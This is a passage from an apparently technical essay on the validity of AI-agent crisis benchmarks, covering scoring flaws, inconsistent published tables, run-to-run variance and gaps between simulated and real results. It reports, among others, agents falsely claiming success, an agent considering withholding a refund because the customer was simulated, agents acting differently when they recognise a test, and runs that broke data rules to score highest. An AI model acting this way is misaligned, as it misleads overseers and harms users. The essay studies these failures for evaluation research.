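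*NRT-Bench*, the reactor benchmark, scores its operator teams on the state of six safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core and containment of radioactivity. At every tick of its clock, the simulator marks each function as intact, degraded or lost. The run ends as soon as one is lost, and the log records which message led to the loss. A language-model judge also annotates individual turns to help researchers find near misses, but its annotations don't affect the main score.

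That score is clear but coarse. A team that lets several functions degrade gets the same score as a team that keeps all six intact, as long as neither team loses a function. More generally, you can't always tell from a final state how the team reached it. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark. In a crisis benchmark, a team could save the reactor by skipping a mandatory check and still get full marks.

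The opposite error is also possible. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a run in which the stored data looked the same before and after the agent's work. A program checking for a change would have recorded a failure, but the log showed that the agent had succeeded. The benchmark therefore gives a language-model judge both the database evidence and the log. A crisis benchmark could reasonably base its main score on the simulated world, count broken procedures separately, and use a judge to explain what went wrong.

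### Equal totals from different failures

Even when a score is sound, teams with similar totals may have failed in different sessions. *NRT-Bench* replayed 149 recorded attack sessions, in which an outsider sends the operators misleading messages, against teams running on four different models. Each team lost a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of the sessions. At least one team lost a safety function in 50 of the sessions, but no session led all four to lose one. The GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 teams each lost one in 17 sessions, at most four of which were the same.

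The choice between those two models could matter a great deal if one type of attack is more likely than another at the buyer's plant. A buyer who looks only at the totals might conclude that it doesn't matter.

The lack of overlap is close to what we would expect if each model failed at its own rate, independently of the others. In that case, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and all four would fail in an expected 0.02. The observed counts were 50 and 0. Each model faced each attack only once in this comparison. A model that failed a session might survive it on a second attempt, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from lasting weaknesses and how much from luck.

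### How the Agent Mars index adds up

Wang combines several measurements into the Agent Mars Performance Index. A measurement X, such as time, becomes X/(X + K), where K is a constant. This is 0 when X is 0, one half when X equals K, and approaches 1 as X grows. The index subtracts the result from 1, so that less time or fewer failures gives a higher score, and multiplies it by a weight. The weights are 0.4 for time, 0.2 for messages, 0 for the share of messages that use direct cross-layer routes, 0.25 for failures and 0.15 for role switches, which occur when a backup takes over an asset. The constants are 20 for time in seconds, 50 for messages, 3 for failures and 5 for role switches. Written out, the index is

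0.4 × 20/(T + 20) + 0.2 × 50/(M + 50) + 0.25 × 3/(F + 3) + 0.15 × 5/(S + 5),

where T is time, M messages, F failures and S role switches. A perfect score is 1.

The formula lets speed make up for incomplete work to a degree that few mission controllers would accept. In Wang's comparison of routing and leadership settings, the science traverse took 61.2 seconds in the slowest configuration and 29.8 in the fastest. That difference raises the time term from 0.099 to 0.161, a gain of 0.062. The first failure in a run lowers the failure term from 0.25 to 0.1875, a loss of 0.0625. If two teams are otherwise equal, one that finishes in 29.8 seconds but leaves out the conditions for aborting the traverse therefore scores about the same as one that takes 61.2 seconds and includes them.

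Each further failure lowers the index by less than the one before, and missing all four deliverables lowers it by only 0.143. A team that stopped at once, sent no messages, produced nothing and switched no roles would have an index of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.107 + 0.15 = 0.857, which is higher than the 0.78 maximum in the result tables. If the team instead spent five seconds on one useless message, it would score 0.77, well above the 0.52 given to complete emergency responses.

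A reader would notice such a team, because Wang lists the components beside the index and the team's failure count would be 4. The example still shows that the index can't rank teams by itself. It is safer to compare teams' time and messages only after confirming that they delivered equally complete plans.

The time depends on the computer system as well as the team, because it includes delays in the network and at the model provider. A ten-second delay would lower the index by 0.027 for a science run lasting 29.8 seconds, but by only 0.0008 for an emergency run lasting 292.9 seconds. Wang acknowledges the problem, reports message counts alongside the times, and suggests replacing seconds with the number of model calls, decision steps or tokens.

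Role switches cause a different problem, which affects one of the more attractive results. The index for the emergency-response scenario rises from 0.52 to 0.54 when the voting procedure is on. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows where the increase comes from.

| Component | Without voting | With voting | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 292.9 s | 307.0 s | −0.0011 |
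| Messages | 33 | 35 | −0.0028 |
| Failures | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.0072 |
| Role switches | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.0103 |
| Total | 0.522 | 0.536 | +0.0136 |

About three quarters of the gain comes from fewer role switches. But the simulator decides at random whether an operator is offline, and a vote among the agents can't bring anyone back online. Over 20 runs, the averages correspond to 12 switches without voting and 4 with it. If switches happen independently and at the same rate under both settings, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

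Without the role-switch term, the gain is 0.003 and depends entirely on the failures, which amount to two in 20 runs without voting and almost none with it. Two failures would both fall under the same setting half the time by chance alone, so there is little reason to think voting helped.

### Checking the published tables against each other

Wang published the formula, the constants and the averages, so a reader can check the numbers without running the software. The simplest check is to look for a configuration that appears more than once.

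The comparison of routing rules includes strict routing with a leader suited to the scenario. The rows with backups switched on in the comparison of backup operators should describe the same configuration, if Wang's stated defaults applied. The caption of that second table gives only the routing rule, but the defaults for the other settings match the first table. The table below gives both sets of times for six scenarios, with the cross-layer times for comparison.

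| Scenario | Strict routing (routing comparison) | Strict routing (backup comparison) | Cross-layer routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | 220.1 s | 188.3 s | 191.9 s |
| Emergency response | 294.8 s | 298.6 s | 292.9 s |
| Science exploration | 56.0 s | 34.1 s | 29.8 s |
| Spacewalk through a radio blackout | 52.9 s | 44.8 s | 41.8 s |
| Dust storm | 45.9 s | 46.1 s | 50.8 s |
| Landing slots | 33.4 s | 39.6 s | 32.9 s |
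| Average of all 13 scenarios | 74.5 s | 68.8 s | 68.7 s |

The two versions of the science exploration scenario differ by 21.9 seconds and two messages (7 versus 5). Switching the backups off changed the time in that scenario by only 1.9 seconds.

The discrepancy matters most for routing. With the first set of strict times, used for the earlier result, cross-layer routing was faster in 12 of the 13 scenarios and saved 5.8 seconds on average. With the second set, it was faster in five and slower in eight, and the average saving was 0.1 seconds. The published numbers don't show which set is more representative. Comparing rows within one table may still be fairer if those runs were done under the same conditions. But the evidence that cross-layer routing is usually faster is weaker than the first table alone suggests.

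The largest saving that Wang reports, 51 per cent on science exploration, also depends on the baseline. Wang compares 61.2 seconds for strict routing with the base commander in charge and 29.8 seconds for cross-layer routing with a geologist in charge, so both the routing rule and the leader change. With the geologist in charge under both routing rules, the saving is 47 per cent if strict routing took 56.0 seconds and 13 per cent if it took 34.1.

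Each run has a whole number of failures, so if Wang ran each configuration 20 times, the average number of failures per run must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. Many rows give 0.01, which would mean 0.2 failures across the 20 runs, and three give 0.12, which would mean 2.4. In the routing comparison, 41 of the 52 rows have an average that isn't a multiple of 0.05.

Psychologists call this the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. *The GRIM Test* applied it to recent articles in leading psychology journals. Of the 71 articles it could check, 36 appeared to contain at least one average impossible for the stated sample size. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that the test works only if the observations are whole numbers and the sample size is known.

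The Agent Mars tables meet both conditions as described, because the failure count is the sum of three whole-number counts and the captions give 20 runs. The published averages, the definition of a failure and the number of runs therefore can't all be correct as stated, though the test can't show which is wrong. Changing 0.01 failures to 0.05 lowers the index by only about 0.003. The inconsistency matters more for a claim about reliability, because a reader can't tell how many of the 20 runs had failures.

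The index also differs between tables for the same row. Daily operations under cross-layer routing, with the default leadership and shared memory, appears in four tables with identical times, messages, failures and role switches. Its index is 0.52 in the routing comparison and 0.54 in the other three tables. Applying the formula to the published averages gives 0.519. Averaging the index over individual runs could give a slightly different number, but the same runs should give the same average in every table. Science exploration has a smaller mismatch, with 0.74 in one table and 0.75 in the others. For the remaining 11 scenarios, the index is the same in the routing and memory comparisons.

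A difference of 0.02 is large on this scale. Wang reports that shared memory raised the index for daily operations from 0.51 to 0.54. The averages give an increase from 0.509 to 0.519, about a third as much. By the same calculation, basic memory, which was faster but had more failures, scores 0.516, nearly the same as shared memory.

### How much identical runs differ

Wang set the temperature to 0 so that differences between configurations would mostly reflect their design. Identical runs still differ in practice, even though a model at this setting always picks the word it rates most likely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs of single coding agents. They paired each of three models with each of two programs for controlling them, tested each pair at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature,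 and ran all 500 tasks of a software-repair benchmark ten times under each condition.

The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation for any pair of model and control program. Qwen3-32B with one of the control programs solved 22.3 per cent of the tasks on average at temperature 0, but single runs ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. A researcher who tested a useless change to that agent with one run before and one run after could easily have seen an improvement of three points.

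The cause is partly in the hardware, because computers round numbers during calculations and the rounding can depend on how the provider groups requests. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and eventually put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

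Such differences have more chances to spread in a team of agents, because one agent's wording becomes part of the next agent's prompt. Results in the supply-chain games described earlier varied widely between runs with identical settings.

For two settings whose scores have the same standard deviation σ between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs that each setting needs as

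n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²,

where Δ is the size of the difference to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, finding a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per setting and finding a one-point improvement takes 36. Each of these runs covers all 500 tasks, which averages out much of the luck on individual tasks. Results on a single scenario can be far more variable.

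In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents try to improve a program that predicts late flights. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The standard deviation between runs of a typical combination (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages (0.0095). With only three runs per agent, a comparison of two agents on the same model would put the weaker one ahead between 28 and 44 per cent of the time.

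Enough runs can still reveal real differences. When the same three agents used a larger model, their average improved by about seven times its standard error. But comparing one run on each model would have favoured the smaller model 28 per cent of the time.

By the formula above, Wang's 20 runs per setting are enough to detect a large effect, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Whether they are enough for the smaller effects depends on the standard deviations, which the tables don't give. In the emergency scenario, voting added 14.1 seconds. With 20 runs, a difference of that size would usually be detected if the standard deviation of the times was below about 16 seconds, and often missed if it was higher.

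The failure counts allow a rough test without a standard deviation. In the emergency scenario, teams without memory averaged 0.60 failures and teams with shared memory 0.10, a total of 12 failures against 2. If failures were independent and equally common under both settings, a split this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. Shared memory is therefore more likely than voting to have a real effect. The evidence is still only moderate, because Wang tested memory in 13 scenarios and this was the most striking result. Several failures could also have come from the same bad run, which would make the split less surprising.

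### Intervals, paired differences and raw logs

Most of these calculations are unnecessary if a benchmark report gives an interval with each difference. If the standard deviation of the times were, for example, 10 seconds under both routing rules, 20 runs of each would give a 95 per cent interval extending 6.4 seconds either side of the difference. Cross-layer routing's saving of 26.2 seconds on science exploration would then have an interval of 19.8 to 32.6 seconds, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Its loss of 4.9 seconds in the dust storm would have an interval from a loss of 11.3 seconds to a saving of 1.5, so it would be unclear which rule was faster.

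Intervals are also useful when no errors are observed. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but the 95 per cent interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6 per cent. The same method gives an upper limit of 17 per cent for a team with no failures in 20 runs. Those 20 runs are therefore very little evidence that the team fails less than once in a hundred emergencies.

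An interval from repeated runs of one scenario leaves out the variation between scenarios and prompts discussed earlier, so it describes only that scenario.

A paired difference compares the two settings on the same case. The report should list the difference for every scenario, and for every session if both settings were tested on the same sessions, as the models were in *NRT-Bench*. The overall average and its interval can go at the bottom. If the simulator generates random outages, it can use the same list for both settings so that neither gains an advantage by chance.

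Raw logs matter most when the summary numbers are inconsistent. For Agent Mars, readers could recount the failures and recalculate the index from a file with one line per run, listing the settings, start time, number of messages and tokens, and every missing deliverable, rule violation and uncontrolled asset. The file would also help them find out why strict routing has two sets of times. Wang asks future studies to release their logs and to report the outage rates, weights, constants and settings they used.

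Full outputs can change how a reader interprets even a correctly calculated score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every program their agents delivered and traced how each one used data. Ten of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing those ten runs hardly changed the gap between the averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

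## Comparing the result with evidence from outside the simulation

A benchmark can pass every check described so far and still be a poor guide to real emergencies, because those checks mainly concern the simulation itself. Criterion evidence compares the score with an independent measure of the same ability. Caban explains that its predictive form tests whether the score predicts performance in deployment. Criterion evidence is the most direct support for extrapolation, the link in Kane's chain between simulated and real performance. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same standard to robots, where a simulated score represents real performance only once it agrees with real trials.

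A simulation can rank teams correctly even when their scores differ from their real-world results. For example, four teams might contain 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of simulated fires but 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of real ones, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging agents by the correlation between their rank on a benchmark's own tasks and their rank on tasks outside it. One common measure is Spearman's correlation,

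ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. In the fire example every d is 0, so ρ is 1. With so few teams, though, a perfect match is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of four teams agree completely 1 time in 24, and two rankings of three teams 1 time in 6.

Patel argues that rankings based on total scores do not carry over to unfamiliar settings, and cites competitions in which the ranking on public tasks changed on hidden ones. The ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier kept their order on a new test set, so rankings seem to be stable in some fields but not in others. Hidden tasks are still tests, and a ranking that stays the same on them may change in real operations.

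No published study seems to have run the same team of agents through both a simulated crisis and a real one. The replay of Three Mile Island described earlier compared a simulation with history, but a moderator kept steering the agents towards the historical outcome. The closest evidence comes from calmer settings, and most of it concerns single agents.

### The same commands in a simulator and a real home

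Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, sent the same commands to a smart-home simulator and to a real home, where a camera recorded when the lights went on and off. They first checked that the camera could distinguish on from off, and discarded sessions in which changing daylight made this impossible.

In the main comparison, all 240 trials with a light passed in the simulator. The table shows how many of them failed in the real home under each check the researchers used.

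| What the researchers checked | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The command's immediate reply showed the task as complete | 240 |
| The home's software reported the right state shortly afterwards | 20 |
| The camera saw the right state shortly afterwards | 42 |
| The light was in the right state once it had settled | 0 |

Zhan and colleagues use the term "false clearance risk" for the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. This risk is 42/240, or 17.5 per cent, for the camera check. For the settled state it is zero, with a 95 per cent interval extending to 1.5 per cent. A single figure for "success in the real home" would have hidden this difference.

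The camera failures all occurred when a light was switching off and the check came within a quarter of a second. Such a delay hardly matters for a lamp, but it could matter a great deal if an agent opened the inner door of an airlock because the software reported the outer door shut.

A second simulator didn't help find these failures. It gave the same result as the first whenever both could assess a case. Of the 120 trials it could assess at the level of the camera check, 21 passed in the second simulator but failed in the real home. Agreement between two crisis simulators would likewise mean little if neither modelled the battery.

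Measurements from the real home did improve predictions. The researchers used them to estimate failure rates and finalized their predictions before testing an arrangement they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor triggered a lamp. The simulated verdict came from the home's own software running with virtual devices. In the larger of two rounds, with 96 trials, trusting that verdict gave an average squared error of 0.317. The researchers' estimates reduced the error to 0.088, and a simple table of past delays for each device and action reduced it to 0.034. The table's advantage may depend on stable conditions, because the researchers controlled the light with curtains in this round. In a smaller round under natural light, their estimates did better than the table, though the difference could be chance.

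The failure rates also depend on the equipment. At two other sites, an office and a second home, relays reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, and the software's report and the settled state were right in every trial. A buyer therefore can't apply the 17.5 per cent from one home to another, let alone to a power station.

Most of these trials used a fixed list of commands. When a language-model agent chose the actions, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 trials, again only when lights were switching off. No trial involved a team of agents, so the study provides no evidence on whether coordination transfers.

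### Simulated people and real people

Many crisis benchmarks include simulated people, such as the civilians in the evacuation simulator or the safety officer in Agent Mars. Two studies have used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, to test how well language models stand in for people. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests such as returning an order, and another model usually plays the customer.

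In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0 per cent of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore gain nearly nine points without improving the agent.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person tried four of 18 tasks. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent).

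With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with a simulated average of 50 per cent, set by design, over the six levels. The error at each level was larger, averaging 15.1 points, but the simulation underestimated success at some levels and overestimated it at others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent.

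Some of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that can complete a task 30 per cent of the time will still fail all five runs about 17 per cent of the time. Selecting tasks with no successes therefore includes some that the agent failed by chance, and it would do better on those in new runs even with the same simulated customer. The gap at the 60 per cent level is harder to explain this way. Running the simulation again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the pattern comes from the selection.

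The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of the first group and 39.4 per cent of the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. An emergency service that tested an agent only with simulated callers could miss a difference of this kind.

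Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons from those with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5 per cent of those with people. With people, the customer more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding an instruction or following only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might neglect to help it deal with confused customers.

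Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose models as simulated users than it did with people.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than people because they tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0 per cent of its messages were short and 49.0 per cent were polite, compared with 29.0 per cent and 15.3 per cent of people's messages. A real caller reporting a fire may well leave out the address, and a team that has practised only on complete reports has never had to ask for it.

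More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like their participants on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The comparison needs a baseline because people also differ from each other. The researchers had three separate groups of people complete the same tasks. The agent's success rate at each difficulty level differed between these groups by 8.1 points on average. For the 16 simulators in the main results, the average difference from people ranged from 9.6 to 22.0 points. On this measure, the best simulator was therefore almost as close to a group of people as another group was.

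The study also compared the benchmark's scores with the customers' judgement. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and they considered 33 per cent of the program's successes to be failures or only partial successes. The program may be right in some of these cases. Advani's study of false claims showed that agents often announce that they have succeeded when the database shows they haven't, and a customer who can't see the database may believe them. In a crisis, residents may likewise be satisfied with a response that has left a gas leak unrepaired.

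The people in both studies were acting out a written task. They hadn't actually lost a parcel or missed a flight, so they may have been more patient than real customers. Neither study shows how frightened people would behave.

### Vending-Bench and real shops

A longer comparison is possible in business, because Andon Labs has tested agents in both simulated and real shops. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The simulated problems include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

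Recent models make money in this simulated world. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol turned its $500 into an average of $14,428 over six runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

The real counterpart is a small shop that Anthropic set up in its offices with Andon Labs. In the first phase, a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and two more agents, and weeks with a loss became rare.

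One of the new agents, a chief executive, set targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the shop gave away half as many items. But the executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots. A second specialist, which designed and ordered merchandise, was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

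This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns a team of agents in a real organisation. However, it is weak evidence about the effect of any single change, because the models, tools, instructions and team all changed over the same months. Customer behaviour changed too, as staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic considers the instruction to check prices and delivery times before replying one of the most useful changes, but did not test it separately.

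Real customers also caused problems that a designer might not think to simulate. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in January, and both agents were ready to agree until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that many staff had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent eventually announced that a human employee had been elected to the post.

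Other real businesses have done worse than the simulated vending machine. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) described a Stockholm café that lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and was then handed to GPT-5.5. When asked to justify the opening hours, GPT-5.5 replied that they were ideal because the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the agent's running costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

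In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which models start real online businesses. Each of three models ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The test's page lists the results for each business, including a service for same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals.

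| Agent | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |
| Starting no business | 0 | $0 |

An Astra model came first both here and in Vending-Bench 2, but this is weak criterion evidence. The two models were different versions, and the simulated one won by earning the most while the real one won by spending the least. Ranks can therefore match even when the scores reward completely different behavior.

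These results show that a profit in one simulated business is weak evidence of how a model would do in a different real one. They don't show that Vending-Bench is a bad simulation of a vending machine, because a new online business has to find customers within 77 hours, while the simulated machine has a year and a fixed kind of trade. Petersson says that real vending machines became workable for agents after about six months of trials, and that the company moved on to a café because the machines had become too easy. A fair test would give the same model the same machine, stock and budget in the simulation and in reality.

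The simulation can also make an agent look worse than it would be in reality. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. It might have paid a real customer. Recognising a test can change an agent's behaviour, so even a bad result is hard to interpret.

### Simulations that start from real records

Real deployments have the opposite weakness, because an incident may happen only once. A radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches when a listener asked for it. The incident shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

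Andon Labs therefore copied the station's accumulated history and simulated what happened from that point, using the same request. Petersson reports 25 trials for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 per cent of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero plays in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent.

Petersson also says that agents with a real history are less likely to treat the situation as a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In one demonstration, an agent in a copied shop said it was running a real shop. Such an answer is limited evidence, since models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

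*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured realism in another way. The researchers took records of real coding work and had a language model simulate the software tools' responses. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information about the deployment, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

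A simulation that fools a model isn't necessarily accurate, because the model that produced it and the model that judges it may overlook the same flaw. The study's comparison with outcomes is therefore more valuable. When the researchers resampled the responses of the model that had produced the records, the rates of different kinds of behaviour were similar to those in the real data. This is criterion evidence about how coding agents behave, though not about how well a team handles an emergency.

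### Agents that work on real incidents

Cloud operators could provide a closer comparison. Software faults are frequent, the operators' systems record them in detail, and benchmarks on live software already imitate the work of responding to them. An operator could test an agent on such a benchmark, use the same agent on its own incidents, and see whether the results agree.

A lower average repair time is not enough to show that an agent has made repairs faster, because operators choose which incidents to give it. Suppose engineers repair routine faults in 20 minutes and complex ones in 120, and the two are equally common, so the engineers' average is 70 minutes. If an agent receives only routine faults and repairs each in 30 minutes, its average is less than half the engineers', even though it takes 10 minutes longer than they do on the same kind of fault.

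The same problem can arise in emergency call handling, where an automated system might take routine enquiries and pass urgent calls to people. Short waiting times would then show that the system relieves the staff, but not that it can handle an emergency. Figures from a company that sells an agent need extra care, since the company can choose which customers and months to report. An operator's record of all its incidents, including those in which staff had to take over, is better evidence.

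### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency planners face the same question about exercises with human participants. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

The exercise's scenario matched much of what happened in Katrina, including water coming over the levees, a huge evacuation, people stranded in flooded neighbourhoods and a long need for shelter. But it projected more than 60,000 deaths, and Katrina killed fewer than 2,000, partly because many more people left before the storm than the planners had assumed.

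The exercise also did not predict how the flood would happen. In the scenario, water flowed over levees that stayed standing. During Katrina, levees and floodwalls gave way, and water kept pouring into the city after the storm passed. Liu and colleagues would call this a transition gap, because the real world changed in a way that the simulation did not allow.

Other problems were known in advance but not solved. The planners knew that many residents had no car, but when Katrina approached, the authorities had not arranged enough buses and drivers to evacuate them, and the detailed plans that the exercise was meant to produce were unfinished. A grader could have given the transport section of a plan full marks in 2004, but that score would not have shown whether the buses would be provided.

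One storm can't show whether exercises improve responses in general. Nobody knows how the same officials would have handled Katrina without the Hurricane Pam exercise. Comparing agencies that practise with agencies that don't is difficult because they also differ in money, staff and experience.

Exercises for officials and simulations with software agents can both leave out the failure that matters most. But officials who attend an exercise get to know each other and may remember its lessons, so it can be worthwhile even if its forecast is poor. A team of agents usually starts the next run unchanged unless it has a lasting memory or its developers revise it. However, researchers can run an identical team hundreds of times, while officials who repeat an exercise have already learned from the first attempt.

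Using software also changes how lessons get lost. Developers can copy a corrected instruction to every agent in minutes, without retraining thousands of staff. But people must still pay for and drive the buses that an agent correctly requests, and replacing the underlying model may undo the correction without anyone noticing.

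## Designing a test whose results carry further

A water company might want to know whether a team of agents could coordinate its response to burst mains. It could write a dozen dramatic scenarios and run each one 20 times, or put the same effort into a test that supports a wider claim.

The company should begin by writing down the claim. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, has a useful format for this. In its exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a "capability target" combines a critical task, the size of the job and a time limit. The company's target might be to isolate the broken main and arrange another supply for every affected hospital within 30 minutes. The company also has to decide how often the team must manage this, say in 95 per cent of bursts. With such a target, a polished plan that omits a hospital fails. Most of the effort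 goes into argument, because managers have to agree on the figure before they see any results, and their own staff may not meet it.

The company can then draw scenarios at random from its records of the past five years, so that the results apply to a definite set of incidents. Bursts that cut off a hospital are rare, so it should draw extra ones and report their results separately. Records often describe a burst as investigators later understood it, so an engineer has to reconstruct what the control room knew at each moment, which could easily take a day per incident. The simulator also has to model the pipes well enough that closing the wrong valve cuts off water to the wrong street.

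To vary the wording, several staff members can each write a version of the opening report, and the company can randomly assign one version to each scenario. This requires no extra runs, although running a few scenarios with every version would show how much the wording matters. Somebody has to check that all versions contain the same facts.

Before developers start adjusting the team of agents, the company should set aside some scenarios and leave them with someone who isn't building it. Holding back the most recent year makes the test more demanding, because pipes, staff and software change over time, as they will after deployment. Held-back scenarios are fully useful only once, because developers who see the failures will fit the next version to them, so each major test needs new ones.

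The company should also run the baselines described earlier on the same scenarios, which requires extra runs and some programming. It can then compare the team's performance with how its own staff handled the same incidents. That comparison is rough, because the staff had other work to do and their recorded response times may start at a different point.

As the variance formula showed, new scenarios usually reduce uncertainty more than repeated runs do. The company could run most scenarios once and repeat perhaps ten of them to see how much the results vary by chance. It should set these numbers in advance, so that nobody stops the test when the results look good.

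Finally, the company should publish the logs, including those of discarded runs. If people or models grade any of the results, readers also need to know how well the graders agree. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field may differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide a deployment and 0.67 for exploratory work. Some logs may be unsafe to publish, because they could reveal, for example, which valve would cut off a hospital. The company may have to keep those logs private and let an outside auditor read them.

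### How much a clean record shows

A team that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Agent Mars runs each of its 13 prompts 20 times, giving 260 runs per configuration. Wang recorded some failures, but if 260 independent runs had produced none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.1 per cent.

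But 20 runs of one prompt are unlikely to be independent. If each prompt always gave the same outcome, the effective sample would be 13, one run per prompt, and the bound would be about 21 per cent.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

260 / (1 + 19ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs that share a prompt.

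| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 | 13 | 21% |

Researchers can't tell from a clean record which row applies, because they need some failures to estimate the correlation. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the team that did fail, if they assume the new version behaves similarly. The bounds in the table are one-sided, so they are slightly lower than the upper ends of the two-sided intervals used earlier. For 20 clean runs, the one-sided bound is 14 per cent instead of 17.

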